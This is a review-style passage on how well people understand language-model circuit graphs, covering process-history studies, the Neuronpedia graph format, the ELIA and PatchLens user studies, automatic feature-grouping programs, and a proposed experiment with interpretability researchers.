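*Evaluating How Level of Detail of Visual History Affects Process Memory* (Ragan, Goodall and Tung, 2015) reports a controlled experiment in which 43 people had 40 minutes to look for a link between arms dealing and the spread of a disease in 100 short documents. Participants could move the documents around the screen, highlight text, write notes and draw connecting lines. They described the steps they had taken afterwards and again about a week later. While doing so, some could see their final screen, some saw a version with less text or none, and some saw a blank screen. Two raters scored the descriptions from 0 to 10 for overall accuracy.

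| What people saw | Score right after the analysis | Score about a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Final screen in full | 7.43 | 6.27 |
| Final screen with only headings, highlights and notes | 6.93 | 6.22 |
| Blank screen | 5.10 | 3.87 |

Even the version with no text, which showed only empty windows, lines and patches of colour, helped people remember the main themes right after the analysis. So a screenshot can be a good memory aid for the person who did the work, but a second researcher has no memories of the analysis for it to bring back.

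Few experiments have tested full histories, and their results are mixed, according to Ragan, Goodall and Tung. Groth and Streefkerk had people inspect three-dimensional molecules with no history, with undo and redo, or with a history tree, and found no significant differences in performance or confidence. Park and Furuta had people plan a trip in two sessions, one or two days apart. Those who could look through screenshots of the first session resumed the task faster.

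Del Rio and da Silva came closest to testing whether a history helps people check someone else's work. They gave scientists maps to analyse and showed some of them the sources and processing steps behind each map. Most scientists with this record completed the tasks, while far fewer did without it. This supports recording where data came from, but the scientists did not have to judge another person's exploration.

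### What a shared circuit graph contains

Neuronpedia publishes the format for its graph files in *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*. Every file must name the model and include the prompt, the nodes with their labels, and the edges with their weights. It can also include the pruning thresholds, the settings and program version that generated the graph, links to the transcoders, and a description. A valid file may therefore omit details that another researcher would need to regenerate the graph.

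A separate part of the file stores what the user has done with the graph, listing the pinned nodes, the supernodes and the last node clicked. The format's term for these is "query parameters", the usual name for settings in a web address, so the address users copy to share a graph probably carries much the same information. Users can also save and reload subgraphs, according to Lin.

All of this describes one state. The format has no field for the order of the user's steps, abandoned groupings, earlier labels, or steering results. A careful user could write these in the description, but the program does not prompt for them. Suppose one researcher groups the Dallas features in five ways and saves the only version in which Texas outweighs the direct route. Another researcher tries that grouping first and stops there. Their files could be identical, although the second result is less likely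 to come from choosing a convenient grouping.

Researchers who run the program themselves can also save the raw graph. According to Hanna and colleagues, they can reload it later for further analysis. A second researcher could do different things with each kind of record:

| Record | What a second researcher can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot of the labelled boxes | Generate a new graph and try to match the picture | Which features are in each box |
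| Neuronpedia graph with pins and supernodes | Open the final view, check the labels, regroup the features and run new steering experiments | Which groupings and experiments failed |
| Raw graph | Prune it at other thresholds and look for missing routes | How the first researcher grouped the features |
| Full exploration history | Go through every recorded view, including dead ends | The reasons for each step, unless the first researcher wrote them down |

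A full history would not take much storage. The nodes and edges stay the same while a user explores a graph, so the browser could store them once and then save only the threshold, pins, groups and labels after each step. To make the history useful for checking claims, the browser would also have to save each steering experiment, including its strength and the model's answer.

### Effort, clutter and missing reasons

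Reading a history takes more effort than storing it. The median Tableau user in Heer and colleagues' logs performed 350 actions, which would take almost an hour to review at ten seconds each. CLUE uses a version of Furnas's degree-of-interest function to show the steps leading to the selected view in detail and shrink the others to dots. Gratzl and colleagues found this useful for medium-sized histories but expect large ones to need other methods. They also admit that CLUE does not record which versions of the data and software the analyst used, so replaying the same steps later could produce a different picture.

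Recording why people took each step is even harder. Ragan and colleagues warn that having to explain every step can distract people from the analysis. Without explanations, though, another person may not know whether a click on a Texas feature was a test of a hypothesis or an accident.

Dou and colleagues found that people could work out a good deal of an analyst's reasoning from a log of the analyst's actions. In Ragan and colleagues' experience, this is easiest when the steps follow a familiar order, and notes matter most when an analyst does something unexpected. A browser could therefore prompt the user for a short note only at moments such as when they abandon a branch or break up a supernode.

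A complete history shows how someone reached a conclusion, but not whether it is correct. If the first researcher wrongly put "Cities in Texas" in the Texas group, a second researcher who replays the session will get the same group and the same wrong total. But the history also shows when the first researcher added the feature, so the second can return to that step and try the other grouping.

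## What has been tested with circuit graphs

Most experiments on reading large graphs used maps, documents, gene data or social networks. Two studies from 2026 come closer to circuit graphs, but both tested beginners, and only one included a circuit graph. No published experiment seems to have tested how well professional researchers understand a graph in Neuronpedia or a similar browser. Researchers have put more work into programs that group and label features, so that people have less to read.

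### Eighteen students and a crowded graph

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes ELIA, a website that explains the inner workings of a language model to non-specialists. The site analyses a prompt on three pages. One shows a heatmap of how much each word of the prompt influenced each word of the answer. Another places the prompt on a three-dimensional map of tasks, such as translating or naming capitals. The third shows a circuit graph, with a "subnetwork explorer" for examining small parts of it. On each page, a second model that can read images writes an explanation of what the user sees.

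Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried all three pages in about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. Novices got 95 per cent right on average, students with some experience of language models 98 per cent, and experts 100 per cent. Eidt and Feldhus take the small gap as a sign that the explanations helped novices catch up.

The questions may just have been easy. A score of 95 per cent on nine questions means less than half a question wrong, which leaves experts almost no room to do better. Nobody answered the questions without the explanations, so the study can't show what the explanations added. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, but with only 18 people it would have had to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant.

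The paper's abstract also reports that users clearly preferred interactive displays to static ones. However, the students compared three different analyses, not static and interactive versions of the same graph. They liked the map of tasks and the subnetwork explorer but found the heatmap confusing. The paper calls the heatmap static in one place and interactive in another. Students may have disliked it because it was hard to understand, regardless of whether it was interactive.

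The interviews are more informative. Students often found the main circuit graph overwhelming but consistently called the subnetwork explorer "very clear". This is what we would expect from Van Ham and Perer's argument for starting with a small neighbourhood. Researchers' graphs are probably even harder to read, because one transcoder they use for Gemma has nearly 100,000 features per layer, while ELIA's has only 512.

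ELIA also checks its own explanations, and 45 of 46 claims about the main circuit graph passed. Some of these checks are weak because the model that wrote the explanations also judges the more abstract claims. It accepted one about the role of early layers for matching a "well-established general principle", so that claim would have passed for any graph.

### A simpler display for beginners

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that shows a grid instead of a graph, with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer of the model. Each cell contains the word that the model's internal state at that token and layer comes closest to predicting. Users can drag a cell from one prompt's grid to another's to copy that internal state across and see whether the answer changes. For example, dragging a cell from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into "The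 Colosseum is in the city of" changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

Before designing PatchLens, its designers watched 13 philosophy graduate students do the same kind of analysis with code and heatmaps. Most found something interesting, but they struggled to design experiments and draw general conclusions. PatchLens therefore replaces the code with dragging, limits each change to one layer and one position, and provides guided exercises with prompts the designers have already checked.

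Lincroft and colleagues then tested PatchLens on 61 people with no formal background in AI. About half used PatchLens, and the rest used Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive lesson on how language models are built.

| Result | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions answered correctly, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
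| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |

Only the differences in mental demand and prompts were clear. The difference in knowledge scores was inconclusive, with a plausible range from 2.8 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.3 more. PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher even though they scored lower on average, so self-ratings would have been a poor substitute for the test.

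The difference in the number of new prompts may not show that PatchLens encourages exploration, because the exercises could explain it just as well as the controls. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its exercises suggest trying one of the user's own, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example on the screen.

The 13 questions covered only what both websites could teach, such as the fact that a model produces text one token at a time. Participants did not have to explain how a model reached a particular answer, which is what a circuit graph is for. The study also had no static version for comparison.

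Lincroft and colleagues describe two experiments that compared interactive lessons with static ones. In a study by Cho and colleagues, people who used Transformer Explainer answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who used blog posts or videos. Zhao and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied census data) compared interactive lessons on four topics with PDFs of the same content. The interactive versions improved understanding of three topics. Scores on the fourth topic, language models, fell in every group, including one that had no lesson.

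The closest evidence about professionals concerns other kinds of interpretability tools. Lincroft and colleagues cite a study in which people who build machine-learning systems trusted such tools too much and drew conclusions the methods could not support.

### Three ways to group features automatically

Grouping and labeling one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). Their program uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to do this instead. The model writes a short description of each feature, based on five passages in which the feature was active and the words the feature makes more or less likely. It then uses these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into named groups. It goes through the remaining features 50 at a time, adding each to a group or leaving it out. Finally, it merges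 groups that mean the same thing, drops irrelevant groups and moves misplaced features.

The model groups the nodes using only their descriptions, the prompt and the most likely answers. Its input does not include the nodes' layers, their positions or the edges between them. A graph of 40 to 80 features costs about five cents, and one with 585 costs about 60 cents.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses fixed rules for the grouping. A language model first writes four or five related prompts, called probes, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The program records where each feature is most active in each probe. On the original Dallas prompt, for example, one feature was active on "is", as if it recognised that word. On the probes, it was also active on "the" and "as", in each case just before "capital". The program therefore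 labels the feature "Say (capital)", meaning that the feature promotes the word "capital".

The rules give each feature one of four roles:

| Role | Where the feature is active across the probes |
|---|---|
| Dictionary | On the same word each time |
| Concept | On several related words |
| Relationship | Across much of the prompt |
| Say X | On small words, such as "is", that come shortly before X |

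Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Researchers can look up which rule put a feature in its group and change the rule if they disagree.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group nodes by their causes and effects. Their graphs consist of neurons, the model's own small processing units, instead of a transcoder's features. For each neuron, the program lists how much each word of the prompt contributed to its activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next word. It then compares two neurons on both lists and combines the results:

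similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a measures how similar the neurons' causes are, and b measures how similar their effects are. Both have a maximum of 1, and the program replaces negative values with 0. Suppose two neurons respond to nearly the same words (a = 0.9) but have different effects on the answer (b = 0.1). The formula gives 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. If their effects are opposite, the result is 0, which helps keep neurons that promote "Austin" apart from neurons that suppress it.

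The program averages these similarities over all the prompts in a dataset and sorts the neurons into clusters. Researchers have to choose the number of clusters. A language model then describes each cluster.

### How the groups compare with people's

Arora and colleagues had an expert and a language model each describe the same eight manually assembled groups for a Dallas graph. A second model read each description and predicted which words would activate the group and which next words it would promote. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values.

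| What the description had to predict | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Words that activate the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Next words that the group promotes | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The procedure favoured the language model, which wrote 20 descriptions of each group and was scored only on the best one. The judge was also a language model, and it may have worked better with another model's wording. People had chosen the groups, so the comparison tests the labels but not the clustering.

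Patel and colleagues tested the grouping of features on 15 graphs that people had already annotated for Hanna and colleagues' software. A language model read a description of each group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to that group. In another test, the model had to pick the five passages out of ten that activated the group's features.

| Who made the groups | Right feature | Right passages |
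|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| The program, from the 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| The program, from all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The program's lead in picking features is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, the judge chose between machine-written descriptions, and the program had used the same kind of descriptions to form its groups. Second, the wrong options were features that nobody had grouped. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, so they probably left out many that would have fitted their groups, which made the wrong options harder to rule out. The test with passages avoids the first problem, and the program and the people did about equally well on it.

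These scores show that the groups are coherent, but a coherent group can still be irrelevant to the answer. Intervening on the model is a better check. Birardi and Paulo tried to make Gemma answer "Austin" to prompts about 49 other states by suppressing the features for the original state and boosting those for Texas.

| Features boosted | States for which it worked, out of 49 | Average number boosted at a time |
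|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 | 97 |
| Groups made by a person | 38 | 4 |
| The 100 most influential features, ignoring labels | 6 | 100 |
| The person's features with shuffled labels | 0 | 3 |

The labels carry information, since boosting influential features regardless of their labels rarely worked. But the person got almost the same result with far fewer features, which would also make the figure more readable. The comparison includes only one graph made by a person, and the program chose which features to suppress in every case.

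In a larger test, Birardi and Paulo tried to switch the answer between all 2,450 ordered pairs of states and succeeded with 73 per cent. They counted a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked at any strength they tried. With all the groups at the standard strength, the rate was 31 per cent. Random features, also tried at different strengths, worked for fewer than 1 per cent of pairs, so the extra attempts do not explain the whole result. The same method succeeded with only 19 per cent of pairs when the question was about painters.

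Patel and colleagues tested whether their program could find an intermediate step, such as Texas, in 100 prompts about the capitals of states and countries. It produced a group of features for the right state or country in 97. Of the other three graphs, it missed the relevant features in two, and pruning had left no such features in the third. Boosting these groups generally made the correct answer more likely, and suppressing them made it less likely.

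This is good evidence that the program can find a step researchers expect, but weaker evidence that it can find an unexpected one. GPT-5 mini's input included both "Dallas" and "Austin", so it could have inferred the Texas step from those words alone. A harder test would include many prompts for which the model skips the obvious step, to see whether the program reports it anyway. On arithmetic prompts, where the mechanism is less obvious, Patel and colleagues found the labels too coarse to capture what researchers already knew.

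### An overview whose author is a model

Circuit-graph browsers lack an overview, which automatic grouping could supply. The group labels could serve the same purpose as the headings that helped Hornbæk and Frøkjær's students. Birardi and Paulo's program reduces a Dallas graph of 1,182 features to eight named groups, few enough to take in at a glance.

But those groups contain only 458 of the features, so the overview omits the other 724. It still scores 0.83 for completeness, compared with 0.70 for the person's 21-feature version. ADAG leaves more for the reader to sort through. Arora and colleagues divided their neurons into 64 clusters, more than the 50 nodes at which people struggled to follow paths in dense diagrams. Their figure shows only the 50 strongest edges and omits any cluster left without one.

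A language model can choose what to show in a simplified figure. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to reduce each graph to its most important paths, based on the graph and its machine-written labels. The researchers made the paper's static figures from these summaries and published interactive versions so that readers could check them.

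Readers have good reason to check cluster labels. Arora and colleagues applied ADAG to a prompt that gets a model to give dangerous advice about pills. Switching off one cluster, labelled "urgent medication reminders", stopped the dangerous advice completely. A reader who saw only the label might conclude that the model gives this advice because it recognises a reminder to take medicine. After looking more closely, the researchers thought the cluster was probably responsible for following instructions in general.

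Researchers can afford to run a program many times, which gives it an advantage over a human author. At five cents each, 20 groupings of the same graph cost a dollar. If the Texas group outweighs the direct route from Dallas in 19 of them, the conclusion doesn't depend much on how one run sorted the features. If it does in only 11, a figure based on a single run would be misleading. Even if the runs agree, the grouping could still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

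Programs may be most useful for choosing which graphs people should read. Patel and colleagues used their program to annotate graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia passages, which would take a person 1,000 to 2,000 hours. The program's annotations would have cost around $50, or about five cents a graph. Another language model rated the results for signs of interesting mechanisms. The researchers reviewed ten of the graphs and found two worth presenting.

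In one, Gemma continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph contained groups for rivers, although the passage never mentions water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it was already preparing to name a river. Few people would have thought to search that graph for rivers. The researchers do not report reviewing the other 990 graphs, so it is unclear how many equally interesting ones the model missed.

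### An experiment with researchers

In all these tests, either a language model judged the labels or the researchers changed the model being studied and recorded its answers. None of the tests checked what people understood after reading an automatically grouped graph. An experimenter could find out which kind of display helps by showing interpretability researchers the same graph in different displays.

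| Version | What the researcher gets |
|---|---|
| Static figure | About a dozen labelled boxes and a short explanation |
| Guided figure | The same boxes and explanation, then access to the features and the full graph |
| Free browser | The full graph, with controls for pruning, tracing and grouping, but no boxes or explanation |

The participating researchers would be tested on how well they understand the model by predicting the effects of interventions. Before the experiment, the organisers would make 20 changes to the model for each graph, such as suppressing the Texas features, and record the results. Participants would then estimate the probability that each change alters the model's answer. The browser's steering controls would have to be off so that participants couldn't look up the results.

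The organisers could score each estimate by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a changed answer as 1 and an unchanged one as 0. An estimate of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the answer changes and 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25, so scores below that show some understanding.

Anyone who knows where Dallas is could guess some of the results without a graph. Participants should therefore predict the results twice, first from the prompt alone and then after studying the graph, and the improvement would measure comprehension. The test should also include prompts for which the obvious guess is wrong, for example because the model goes straight from the city to the capital.

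Half the interventions should involve features in the author's boxes, and half features the author left out. A static figure might be enough for the first half. If the figure's readers did much worse than browser users on the second half, the difference would measure what people lose by relying on the author's selection.

With 24 researchers, each using all three versions on different graphs, the experiment would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between two versions. It could easily miss smaller differences. At two hours per person, it would take 48 hours of researchers' time, about as long as annotating 24 to 48 graphs by hand.

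The organisers should report speed and preference separately from the prediction scores. To measure discovery, they would also need to count what participants noticed without being asked, as in Saraiya and colleagues' insight method, and check those observations on new prompts. A fourth version, with boxes made by a program such as the one by Patel and colleagues, would test whether readers still need a human author.
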